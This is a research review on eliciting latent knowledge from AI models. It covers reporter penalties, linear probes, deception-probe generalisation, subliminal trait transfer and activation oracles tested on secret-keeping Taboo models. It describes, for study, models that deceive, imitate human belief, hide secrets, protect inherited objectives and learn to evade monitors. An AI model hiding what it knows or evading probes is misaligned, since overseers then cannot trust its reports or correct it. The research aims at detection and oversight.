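Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the new training would gradually remove the old objective. Training puts some pressure on an optimiser's own objective as long as that objective affects its behaviour in training. Once the optimiser behaves fully as the training rewards, its own objective hardly affects its outputs, so little would change that objective apart from random drift and any penalty on the model's complexity or running time. They describe the objective as "crystallizing". If they are right, correct answers during fine-tuning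 are weak evidence that the old objective has gone.

Even then, the copy would not necessarily hide what the target knows. If they share an objective that concerns the outside world, hiding it may serve that objective. If each model's objective concerns only its own score or survival, the copy may have little reason to protect the target. If the target has no such objective, the copy has none to inherit, so an extractor made this way is least trustworthy when the target is most dangerous. Developers could start from an unrelated model instead, but it would have to learn to read unfamiliar activations.

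Christiano and colleagues advise against a related practice, sharing parameters between the predictor and the reporter, but for a different reason. To predict footage that includes people, the predictor needs a good model of how people think. A reporter that shares its parameters can reuse this model to predict what a person would answer, which may make the human simulator easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues think this reuse is almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter are trained together.

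Sharing parameters might let the reporter learn from fewer examples, which would make labelling errors less of a problem. If it needed only 10,000 examples, developers could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000, because the training set would then probably contain no errors. But Christiano and colleagues don't want to speed up learning this way, and they accept that the reporter may need a lot of data. Keeping the parameters separate would not stop the reporter from learning to model people by itself, which may still be simpler than translating from the predictor.

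They are concerned about a bias towards imitating people and do not discuss inherited aims here. An extractor copied from the target faces both risks because it starts with the target's dispositions and model of people, although its weights can then change without affecting the target's.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Experiments show that a disposition can also pass between models without anyone copying it directly. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs and picks up a trait that those outputs never mention. The effect is most consistent when both derive from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026).

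Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely follow the original design. They instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal and then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and separators, and train a fresh copy of the same base model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. This student never sees the instruction about the animal. They then ask it 50 questions, such as "What is your favorite animal?", and collect 100 answers to each.

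Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before this training. After training on numbers from a teacher instructed to love wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% when the researchers used the model's standard opening instruction in both training and testing. When they left that instruction out of the test, the figure was only 12.9%.

The effect also depended on how they trained the student. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. A number called the rank determines the size of this addition. The effect was 50.4% at rank 32, 20.8% at rank 8 and 10.3% at rank 512, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. That may not explain every case, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o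 and GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose the training procedure.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the effect mainly to a single direction in the model's activations. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in this direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait reached the student. When they instead reset a trained student's activations along the direction it had learned, more than half of the behaviour disappeared. They think the trait rarely passes between different models because those models represent concepts differently. They too found subliminal learning only with low-rank training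 such as LoRA.

These results suggest that if developers build an extractor from the target's base model and train it with LoRA on text the target wrote, removing suspicious content from that text may not keep the target's dispositions out of the extractor. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher had acquired its trait through fine-tuning rather than from a prompt. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed chains of models, each trained on the previous one's outputs, and found that a trait decayed slowly if it reached the first student at all.

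Testing the extractor for a single trait could also miss a transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's trait can make a related trait more common in the student, sometimes increasing it more than the original trait. For example, a teacher with one favourite colour might give the student a preference for a different one.

However, a preference for wolves is very different from an objective that a model plans to protect, and these experiments tested ordinary language models, not extractors. The experiments may not even show that preferences are transmitted. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in the preference studies always favour the thing in question, so a student might acquire only the concept and not the preference. A student that had just become more likely to mention wolves could score the same as one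 that preferred them.

### Why most extractors may never develop aims

Most extractors perform tasks that give them little opportunity to develop aims. An oracle answers questions about activations, which is a narrow task compared with running a business or writing software. It has no memory between questions, so it cannot tell whether an earlier lie worked or build on it later. Its training scores each answer against a label, regardless of what people do after reading it. An answer that matches its label scores no higher if it leads people to release a dangerous model than if it leads them to stop it.

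These seem good reasons to expect that training on questions will not create a lasting objective, but they are less reassuring about an objective that the extractor inherits. Such an objective would be in its weights every time someone asked a question, so the extractor would not need to remember earlier answers to keep hiding the same fact. Training that ignores the effects of answers would not reward the objective, but would not necessarily remove it either. Narrow training can also have broad effects. Nief and colleagues cite work by Betley and colleagues in which training language models on a narrow task made them broadly misaligned.

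The reasons to doubt that an extractor would acquire a new objective are weaker for an auditing agent. Its task is open-ended, because it chooses which tests to run and which leads to follow. It needs a record of its findings during an investigation, and developers might let it keep notes between investigations. Its actions also have effects beyond its answer, since it may run the target or alter files, and its verdict may determine whether developers release or retrain the target.

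An auditing agent might still earn no reward for those effects. If developers train it only on whether it finds problems they planted, its reward depends on its findings and not on what happens to the target afterwards. But if they want an agent that makes models safer over a series of audits, they might reward it according to how the later models turn out. This would train it on a task where its actions have lasting consequences, which is where Hubinger and colleagues think a lasting objective is most likely to arise. Developers could avoid this by rewarding only findings they can verify, and could also erase the agent's notes between audits and give it read-only tools. The agent would still have an open-ended task and any objective it had inherited.

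## Does a small or fast extractor avoid the problem?

A linear probe cannot scheme because it is too simple to plan. Keeping a more capable extractor small, or giving it too little time to plan, might also prevent scheming. But a human simulator misleads people without planning, so these limits help against it only if an honest extractor fits within them more easily than the simulator does.

Christiano and colleagues looked for penalties that would have this effect. During training, they would minimise

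*answering error* + λ × *penalty*

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The direct translator and the human simulator both have an answering error of zero on the training questions, so training should prefer whichever has the lower penalty. A larger λ strengthens that preference but cannot reverse it. For each penalty they found a reason for hope, and then a case in which it would fail.

### When the wrong reporter is the simpler one

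A penalty on complexity looks promising at first because the direct translator seems simpler than the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, a method for drawing conclusions from it, and a way to get the footage out of the predictor. The translator only has to describe how each human concept is represented in the predictor's variables.

However, the simulator's size depends on people, not on the predictor, while the translator grows as the predictor's way of representing the world moves further from the human one. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a human simulator takes 1,000,000 bits to specify, and that each layer of abstraction between the human's concepts and the predictor's variables adds 300,000 bits to the translator.

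| The predictor represents the room as | Layers | Direct translator (bits) | Human simulator (bits) | The penalty favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid bodies | 1 | 300,000 | 1,000,000 | Direct translator |
| Molecules | 2 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 | Direct translator |
| Atoms | 3 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 | Direct translator |
| Fields | 4 | 1,200,000 | 1,000,000 | **Human simulator** |

The translator can lose even if it is tiny compared with the predictor. If the predictor takes 10 billion bits, the translator in the last row is 0.012% of its size.

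Developers could train a separate reporter for a single question, so that the translator needs to cover only a few concepts. This would shrink the simulator much less, because answering even one question well may draw on anything a person knows. If the translator shrank to 30,000 bits a layer, it would still become larger than the simulator, but not until the 34th layer.

Christiano and colleagues make the argument more exact with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. In their example, people see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block and recognise objects from changes in these totals. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator stores how the objects behave, and its size grows more slowly, so it is simpler if the objects are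 large enough.

They concede that the physics example is not very realistic and could not continue forever, because the physical world is finitely complex. But they think translation could already be quite complicated for existing networks, whose inner workings look complicated. The argument doesn't establish which side of the crossover real models are on.

### Penalising time and late variables

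A penalty on computation time relies instead on the translator being faster than the human simulator. The simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even a simple question, while the translator can often look up something the predictor has already computed. This advantage may increase as the predictor grows.

If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to consult a great many of them to answer almost any question, while the simulator's work stays roughly constant as long as the training cases are easy for a person to reason about. Developers could add cases that take an enormous amount of computation, such as reading an encrypted message without the key. But the predictor may be unable to read the message either, in which case the translator gets no more answers right than the simulator does. Christiano and colleagues still found this counterexample less discouraging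 than the earlier ones, because they could not rule out a clever set of training cases that would make honest translation the faster method.

Their next penalty depends on which parts of the predictor the reporter reads. The predictor computes the footage last, so a reporter that depends on the finished footage is suspect. For example, a robber might take the diamond and put up a fake screen that rips long afterwards. A direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. A human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip, because that determines what people will believe. The penalty would therefore count all the computation that went into the variables the reporter reads. It would also have to count the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading the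 predictor's inputs and recomputing everything else.

This fails when it becomes clear what people will believe before it becomes clear what is true. Suppose a very competent robber first tampers with the camera, and will go ahead with the theft only if nobody can ever detect it. At the moment of tampering, the predictor may not yet have determined whether the theft will happen, but it is already clear that nobody will believe it did. The reporter that stops at the first argument for either safety or a belief in safety will then answer "the diamond is safe", before the honest reporter finishes.

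### Penalising reporters that work with any predictor

A direct translator is like a dictionary for one predictor. To determine whether a diamond is in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. In another predictor, those variables would mean something else, and the translator would produce gibberish. The human simulator needs only the variables that hold the footage, so it works with any predictor that stores footage in the same place.

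Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a penalty equal to the logarithm of the number of predictors with which a reporter works well. Nobody could count those predictors directly, so developers would estimate the number by searching for a simpler predictor that still gives plausible answers through the same reporter. If the search easily finds one, the reporter is not very specific to the original predictor.

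A bad reporter can get around this by memorising what its predictor should look like. Before each answer, it checks a random part of the predictor against what it memorised. If they don't match, it gives a nonsensical answer. Otherwise it imitates a human as before. The reporter now works with only one predictor, and the checks take hardly any computation.

All it really needs is space to store a description of the predictor. That description can be short even for a huge predictor, such as a physical simulation that applies a few laws to a vast number of atoms. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the penalty can be defended by arguing that a good predictor must also describe the starting state of the world, including the people in it, and so cannot be simple. They do not consider the matter settled, though, and they see significant promise in the penalty when the reporter is much less complex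 than the predictor, which they say seems to be the typical case.

Their counterexamples are weaker evidence against using such penalties in practice than against relying on them as a guarantee, because each penalty discourages imitation in some range of cases. But people cannot easily tell whether their own predictor falls in that range. That depends on how the predictor represents the world, and they want the reporter because they don't know how it does.

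### Can the smallest circuit scheme?

A penalty on size or time might still prevent scheming, even if it doesn't prevent imitation. Christiano (2018) considered an extreme version of this in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, asking whether the smallest boolean circuit (a network of logic gates without loops) that solves a problem could be a "daemon". A daemon is a system with its own goals that solves the problem only because doing so serves those goals.

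Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that solves a problem could not be a daemon. A daemon has to use some gates to decide whether to predict well, and during training it always decides to. Replacing those gates with a fixed "yes" would give a smaller circuit that solves the problem equally well and can never decide to stop.

This is an intuition, not a proof. Christiano saw two obstacles to proving it. First, nobody had precise definitions of terms such as "daemon". Second, the daemon's scheming and its useful work could be so entangled that no efficient procedure can separate them, as in a program deliberately scrambled with cryptography. The smaller circuit might still exist, but nobody could prove this by showing how to build it efficiently.

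Hubinger (2019) argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that even the smallest circuit can be deceptive. The argument concerns tasks that a circuit solves by learning, such as "classify this image according to this training data". Hubinger considers the smallest circuit whose expected score, averaged over a set of such tasks, reaches some threshold. He assumes that this circuit searches for a good policy for each task and then runs it, and that on one task the search finds a deceptive policy.

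Now combine the tasks into one large task that begins by drawing one of the *N* at random and then continues as that task. The expected score on the large task is

*V*(π) = (1/*N*) × Σ *V*ₜ(π)

This is the same average as before, so a circuit reaches *B* on the large task exactly when it reaches *B* on average over the set. The smallest circuit that does so is therefore the same in both cases. So there is a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively on some inputs.

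The circuit searches for a policy that solves the problem. The circuit itself is not scheming, but the quickest search does not necessarily find the quickest policy, and the policy it finds may scheme. A penalty on the outer circuit doesn't apply to that policy, which Hubinger calls the problem of "forwarding the guarantee".

Most of the disagreement is about the assumptions. One commenter pointed out that the proof would work for any property, not just deception. The proof also doesn't use the search, only the claim that the smallest circuit for the set misbehaves somewhere. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, but answered that the search makes the claim about the smallest circuit plausible.

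Another commenter asked why the smallest circuit would learn at all. People use machine learning to recognise images because they cannot write the direct program, even though it would be faster. If pressure for speed removes scheming as unnecessary computation, it should also remove the search and keep only its result. In the extreme, the circuit could be a table of answers. Hubinger replied that a table, unlike a learning algorithm, grows with every task it has to cover. He gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function, where it is hard to see what would do better than gradient descent. The commenter agreed that a table would do worse over an unlimited range of inputs, but still expected a combination of good heuristics to beat learning.

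Another counterexample needs no learning. Suppose a circuit must predict what a person would say after *n* steps of thought, for any *n* up to some limit. It could simulate every step and then select the *n*th answer, but a smaller circuit would skip the selection and always give the last answer. The smaller circuit would pass training if the simulated person resolved never to use the extra steps to change an answer to any question that could appear in training. The person could still change answers to other questions. This matters for extractors because a human simulator also contains a model of a person, though that model is presumably far too crude for the simulated person to make such a resolution.

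Hubinger's first assumption seems unlikely to hold for a reporter that reads fixed variables, because one translation works for every input. It is much more likely to hold when the predictor learns during a prediction, because learning may then be the quickest way to get a translation for each input. So a time penalty offers the least protection against the downward regress. Asking for a certificate of how the inner search was done might fix this, but it is unclear whether any speed penalty works well enough to apply again inside the reporter.

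### Real networks are not minimal circuits

Developers fix a network's size in advance, and gradient descent then adjusts its weights without trying to save time, so they are not searching for the smallest circuit. Christiano thought the question mattered little in itself because almost every realistic learning procedure strongly favours simplicity, and a simple optimiser can take a long time to run. Hubinger points out that most of the simple objectives such an optimiser could have are not the intended one.

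A fixed architecture limits how many steps a network can perform in sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps such as written reasoning. The paper gives upper bounds on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models and provides a tool that calculates them for any neural network. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves limits on what a trained transformer, the usual kind of language model, can do without the content of its written reasoning. These limits hold regardless of how the model was trained.

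This suggests limiting the length of an extractor's answer as well as the size of its network. An extractor that must immediately answer "yes" or "no" gets one pass through its layers. If it writes several paragraphs first, it gets another pass for every word or part of a word, and it can use that extra computation even if the text doesn't faithfully describe its reasoning. But one pass through a large network is still a lot of computation, and a limit on computation doesn't show that planning is impossible within it.

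### Does a probe read the model or learn the task?

Linear probes are so simple that the debate about circuits doesn't apply to them. Researchers have worried instead that a successful probe may reveal little about the model. If activations preserve all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data could learn any task from them, including tasks the model never does.

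Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to label each word with its part of speech. They then built a control task with the same 45 labels, but gave each distinct word a random label that it kept in every sentence. If "cat" happened to get the label for adverbs, it was an adverb everywhere. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They define

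*selectivity* = *accuracy on the real task* − *accuracy on the control task*

The table gives their results in per cent, with selectivity in percentage points.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Same network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large network are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network is nearly as good at memorising nonsense as it is at the real task, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing the network to 10 hidden units barely lowered its accuracy and made it far more selective. Dropout, a popular technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably help.

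Even a linear probe can learn a lot by itself. Hewitt and Liang also tested one on a version of ELMo whose context-reading layers were untrained, and it still labelled 96.3% of words correctly. The simplest probe was not always the most accurate, however. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a network with two hidden layers reached 92.8% after tuning, compared with 91.0% for the simplest probe. Some of the information may be stored in a form that a very simple probe cannot read.

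Later researchers questioned what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the control task is unlike language, where "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next. The best model for the control task only memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), researchers used a prompted language model as the probe, and it scored 74.48% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective probe they tried, but their other tests indicated the opposite. They concluded that a representation might contain information about random labels, so success on a control task is not always due to the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead to measure how compactly one can describe the labels given the activations.

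Researchers still use control tasks, often tailored to a shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would let it solve a task when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore trained control probes on the real labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another (an AUROC of 0.5 is chance).

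High selectivity shows that a probe did not simply memorise its training labels, but not which property it reads. A probe that detected what people will believe could be perfectly selective, because that too is a real property that the predictor may represent. A linear probe is far too small to simulate a person, but it doesn't need to if the predictor has already computed what people will believe. The complexity penalty doesn't help either, since reading the predictor's forecast of human opinion could be as simple as reading the truth.

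### How well truth and deception probes generalise

Researchers test a probe on cases unlike its training data to find out which property it reads. Probes for truth and deception usually do very well on familiar cases and unevenly on others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), researchers trained linear probes on several kinds of truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B. Each scored above 0.95 on its own kind. Probes trained on any of five types of truth also worked well on the other four, but they failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on what the researchers call expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the ordinary types of truth, well below chance, which means it tended to rank false statements above true ones.

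Such a failure could mean that the model has no general representation of truth, or that the training data led the probe to the wrong representation. The same experiment supports the second explanation, because a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reached a similar conclusion with Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored above 0.96 on clean tests but were very fragile when the text changed. Jayabahu notes that a change of style alone reduced the probes on the largest model to chance. When Kumar added varied styles to the training data, average scores on styles left out of training rose to between 0.979 and 0.983. The probes were still linear, so their small size was not the problem.

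*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) gives a reason for these failures. A probe usually has fewer training examples than the model has activations, so many directions fit the examples perfectly, and training can settle on any of them. Earlier probes were actually detecting negation, how probable the text was, its style, or whether the scenario involved deception. When such a cue is linked to lying in training but to honesty in the test, the probe's classifications reverse. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes, all linear, on models playing characters who contradict the facts, and treats the test mainly as a comparison of training data.

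A probe can transfer perfectly to new subjects without having learned to detect lies in general. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) scored 1.000 on the other two. The study used only 12 facts per subject and a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. More importantly, the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, and the researchers warn that the probes may have learned to recognise the template. A stricter test would change the way the model lies as well as the subject.

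Training on many kinds of cases is clearly the best remedy in these studies, but it requires correct labels for each kind. The researchers had these labels because they told the model to lie or chose statements they knew to be true or false. The vault's owners have no correct label for a flawless false image. Varied training cases would still rule out some wrong readings, which helps a lot if the remaining ones are unlikely.

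A target model can also learn to evade a probe, even though the probe has no aims. Jayabahu cites Gupta and Jenner (2025), who found that monitors became highly vulnerable once a model was rewarded for evading them. In such a case, training has changed the activations the monitor reads.

### What a small extractor gives up

The simplest probes have no room for hidden goals. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a "mass-mean" probe, whose direction is the average activation in deceptive cases minus the average in truthful ones. The probe takes the dot product of a new activation with this direction and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. Researchers don't need to ask whether such a procedure is deceptively aligned, only whether it measures deception, which they can investigate with better test cases.

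But the probe answers only one fixed question. If the owners also want to know whether someone has tampered with the camera, they have to think of that question in advance and train a second probe on its own labelled examples. The property may also be one that no linear probe can read. *Beyond Liars' Bench* compares linear probes with more complicated ones partly to test whether deception is such a property. A larger probe may recover more information, but it also has more capacity to learn the task for itself, as Hewitt and Liang found.

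An activation oracle can answer questions that nobody anticipated, and it may combine information that no single direction contains. The same capacity lets it learn to guess from the wording of the question, repeat what is usually true, or, in the worst case, protect an objective it inherited. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a glass copy. A probe that detects whether the thief left the pedestal empty would miss this, and the owners would have a probe for copies only if they had thought of that possibility. If they asked an oracle what was on the pedestal, it could report the copy, but it could also answer "a diamond" because that was the right answer in nearly every training case.

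## Do extractors trained to answer questions report what they read?

An activation oracle may answer correctly by guessing, so researchers plant hard-to-guess facts in a target model and test whether oracles can report them. Oracles recover many of these facts but miss some that other methods can find in the same activations.

### Putting activations into a prompt

The method comes from LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about a language model's activations, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024. They fine-tuned a model on synthetic conversations in which an assistant was told to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate. The model received activations from a conversation and learned to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Other researchers then trained similar models for other narrow purposes, such as describing what a target model believes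 about its user. Karvonen and colleagues wanted a single model that could answer any question, and called it an activation oracle.

To use an oracle, a researcher runs the target on a text and saves its activations at a chosen layer, one for each token (a word or part of a word). The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, a question mark as a placeholder for each saved activation, and a question in English. After the oracle's second layer, the researcher changes the oracle's own activation at each placeholder from *h* to

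*h* + |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|

where *v* is the saved activation and |*v*| is its length. The added part has the direction of *v* and the length of *h*, so the oracle receives the direction of the target's activation but not its size. Karvonen and colleagues add to *h* instead of replacing it because, when they replaced it at this layer, the activations at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training.

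They train each oracle on about a million examples of three tasks.

| Training task | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Predict the tokens just before or after the ones that the activations come from |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true or a review is positive |
| System prompt questions | 64,000 | Answer LatentQA's questions about an assistant's instructions |

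Context prediction needs no labels, so any text can provide training examples. The researchers train the oracle only on activations from the original target model, then use it on fine-tuned versions of that model without retraining it.

### Four tests with hidden facts

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on four auditing tasks. Three use models that Cywiński and colleagues trained to keep secrets. Each of the 20 Taboo models, named after the word game, gives hints about one word but never says it. Other models behave as if the user has a particular gender but deny knowing it. The remaining model follows an encoded instruction without revealing it.

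The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. It scored 59% against 52% on the encoded instructions, and about 97% on the user's gender. In a much simpler kind of method, which needs no access to internals, researchers get the target to complete a user's message that begins "The secret is...". The oracle matched or beat this kind of method on only two of the three tasks.

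For the fourth task, the researchers fine-tuned six models on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and gave the oracle the difference between each model's activations before and after fine-tuning. An auditing agent that used the oracle's answers scored an average of 2 out of 5, the same as with an earlier method that needed tuning for each case. A score of 2 means the agent identified the subject of the training but not that the advice was bad. Higher scores may have been impossible for most of these models, because only one of the six misbehaved noticeably on other subjects.

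These results are encouraging for a method that was never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. But the researchers could make some choices only because they knew the secrets, and an auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding couldn't tune the method this way. They wrote two questions for each secret and kept the one that did better on validation prompts. On the Taboo models, the oracle did noticeably better with a single activation, taken where the assistant's turn begins, than with activations from the whole prompt. The choice of layer can matter even more. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) trained an oracle for the larger model Qwen3.6-27B. It found secret words 6% of the time with activations from halfway through the target model's layers, and 41% of the time with activations from three quarters of the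 way through.

### Reading activations or rebuilding the text

An oracle can answer correctly without learning anything beyond what the text shows. It is mostly trained to predict tokens near an activation, so it may reconstruct the text and answer from that. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, call this text inversion and use it to explain many apparent successes of the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues released for Qwen3. They found that the answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that the oracles confidently made things up when pushed to be specific. Their forum post on the same work, *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), reports some success on tasks close to the training data, but says it was very hard to tell how well the oracles worked.

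An oracle that relies on text inversion behaves much like the human simulator. If the target reads a guard's report that the diamond is safe, the oracle could reconstruct the report and answer as someone reading it would, even if the target's activations also represent the report as false.

Karvonen and colleagues tried to rule this out by fine-tuning models on biographies of 100 fictional people and then giving them only a name. The oracle had to state facts that were not in the prompt, such as the person's favourite food. The researchers had shuffled these facts among the people, so guessing from a name's nationality would not help. Accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to 14% for the open models, and reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles read something, though not much of what the models had learned, since the open models answered the same questions directly with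 over 80% accuracy. The models may not have stored the facts in a very usable form, because they did hardly better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions.

The Taboo models provide another test. Torrielli and colleagues point out that the target's text never contains the secret word, so an oracle that only repeats reconstructed text will answer wrongly. Some of the errors they found were of this kind, with the oracle copying a word from the target's prompt or from its own question. But if the target has just written a good hint, an oracle could reconstruct the hint and guess the word from it.

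Better training questions should discourage text inversion. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) had a language model split a target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. They wanted questions that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but perhaps answerable from its activations. Replacing the LatentQA questions with these raised an oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where chance is 0. Further changes, including the use of activations from five neighbouring layers, raised it to 0.435. The oracles also became less vague and invented fewer details, although Bauer and colleagues say the oracles still do so often.

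Later training methods still give extractors some incentive to reconstruct text. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives its oracle activations from every layer of the target model, but 37.5% of the oracle's training mix is predicting ordinary web text around the activations. Another 25% is predicting what the target will write, which may require more than reconstructing the visible text.

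Text inversion is especially hard to rule out when the question is about a model's beliefs. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, researchers give the oracle the options "evaluation" and "deployment" in both orders and average the results. This corrects for a tendency to choose whichever option comes last, but the oracle could still reconstruct the prompt, judge for itself that it looks like a test, and answer "evaluation". To rule that out, researchers would need cases where the prompt looks the same but the target's belief differs.

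### When an oracle knows more than it writes

An oracle may extract the right answer from the activations and still write something else. Torrielli and colleagues tested this with four oracles and 20 secret words, using 6,000 samples for each oracle. They compared the answer the oracle wrote freely with whichever of the 20 words it assigned the highest probability. Without activations, the oracle would receive the same input in every case, so it could be right only 5% of the time.

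| Oracle | Correct in free text | Correct when scoring 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

In almost all the wrong free-text answers, the oracle named none of the 20 words and instead wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. Torrielli and colleagues think these generic words compete for probability with the right one, and a list of candidates removes the competition. But an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such list.

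Bauer and colleagues found a similar gap on yes-or-no questions. When asked to detect sycophancy from a model's written reasoning, the original kind of oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, because it answered "No" in almost every case. But when they ranked the cases by how much probability the oracle gave to "Yes" relative to "No", it scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. Some reported failures of oracles are therefore failures to express an answer. Researchers who can inspect the oracle's probabilities can recover some of the missing information, but someone who reads only its answers would still get a "No".

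Asking the oracle how confident it is doesn't help, because the Gemma-2-9B oracle rated its confidence 100 out of 100 on essentially every sample. Repeating the question is more useful, because wrong guesses tend to vary. Bauer and colleagues asked for a secret word ten times and kept only the cases where at least eight answers agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Checking for agreement would not reveal an oracle that had learned to make the same omission every time.

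### Training on a hidden word

Bersia and Gaintseva found such an omission when they trained oracles on activations from Taboo models, even though this training makes the oracle familiar with the model it will examine.

Bersia and Gaintseva chose five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag and book) and fine-tuned four versions of Qwen3-8B on each, for a total of 20 targets. Cooperative targets gave hints, while strict ones learned to refuse attempts to extract the word. Half the targets of each type trained only on Taboo data, and the other half on an equal mix of Taboo data and ordinary conversations. They then trained oracles with the recipe of Karvonen and colleagues, changing only the model that supplied the activations. That model was the original Qwen3-8B for the base oracle and one of the Taboo targets for each of the others.

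They tested the oracles while the targets were doing five different things. The table shows the percentage of cases in which an oracle named the exact word, for cooperative targets trained only on Taboo data. The figures are averages over the five words, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| What the target was doing | Base oracle | Oracle trained on a target with another word | Oracle trained on a target with the same word |
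|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a hint | 94 | 71 | 35 |
| Responding to a demand for the word | 74 | 50 | 18 |
| Responding to a request to think of the word silently | 82 | 51 | 18 |
| Giving a fixed neutral reply | 68 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Answering an unrelated question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 94%, 71% and 35% that Bersia and Gaintseva give as their main result match only the hint condition, though the paper describes them as averages over all the conditions. Counting close associates as correct, such as "tree" for "leaf", raises the figures to 99%, 86% and 51%, so the same-word oracles were not just choosing a near synonym.

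The neutral replies are the best test of whether an oracle reads the target's activations, because each reply is a fixed phrase, such as "I understand.", that contains no clue to the hidden word. The base oracle still found the word in 68% of cases, which is strong evidence that it was using the activations. Oracles that had trained on any Taboo target almost completely lost this ability, whichever word that target was hiding. Training on a Taboo target therefore impaired the oracles generally, as well as on that target's word.

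The specific drop is easier to see with targets that also trained on ordinary conversations, because their oracles' scores fell less overall. On neutral replies, the average was 84% for the base oracle, 33% for oracles from targets with another word and 15% for oracles from targets with the same word. For hints, the averages were much closer: 78%, 73% and 66%.

Bersia and Gaintseva also trained a target to hide both "leaf" and "moon", and gave the same activations to different oracles. When this target gave hints, the base oracle assigned an average probability of 0.060 to "leaf" and 0.320 to "moon". The leaf oracle assigned 0.011 to "leaf" and 0.239 to "moon", while the moon oracle assigned 0.069 to "leaf" and 0.143 to "moon". Each oracle therefore reduced the probability of its own training word by a larger proportion than that of the other word, although the moon oracle still assigned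 "moon" a higher probability than "leaf".

The outputs of these oracles showed little sign of doubt. On hints about leaves, the leaf oracle assigned its top guess an average probability of 0.86, about the same as the base oracle's 0.80. But it assigned the word "leaf" only 0.28, compared with the base oracle's 0.63.

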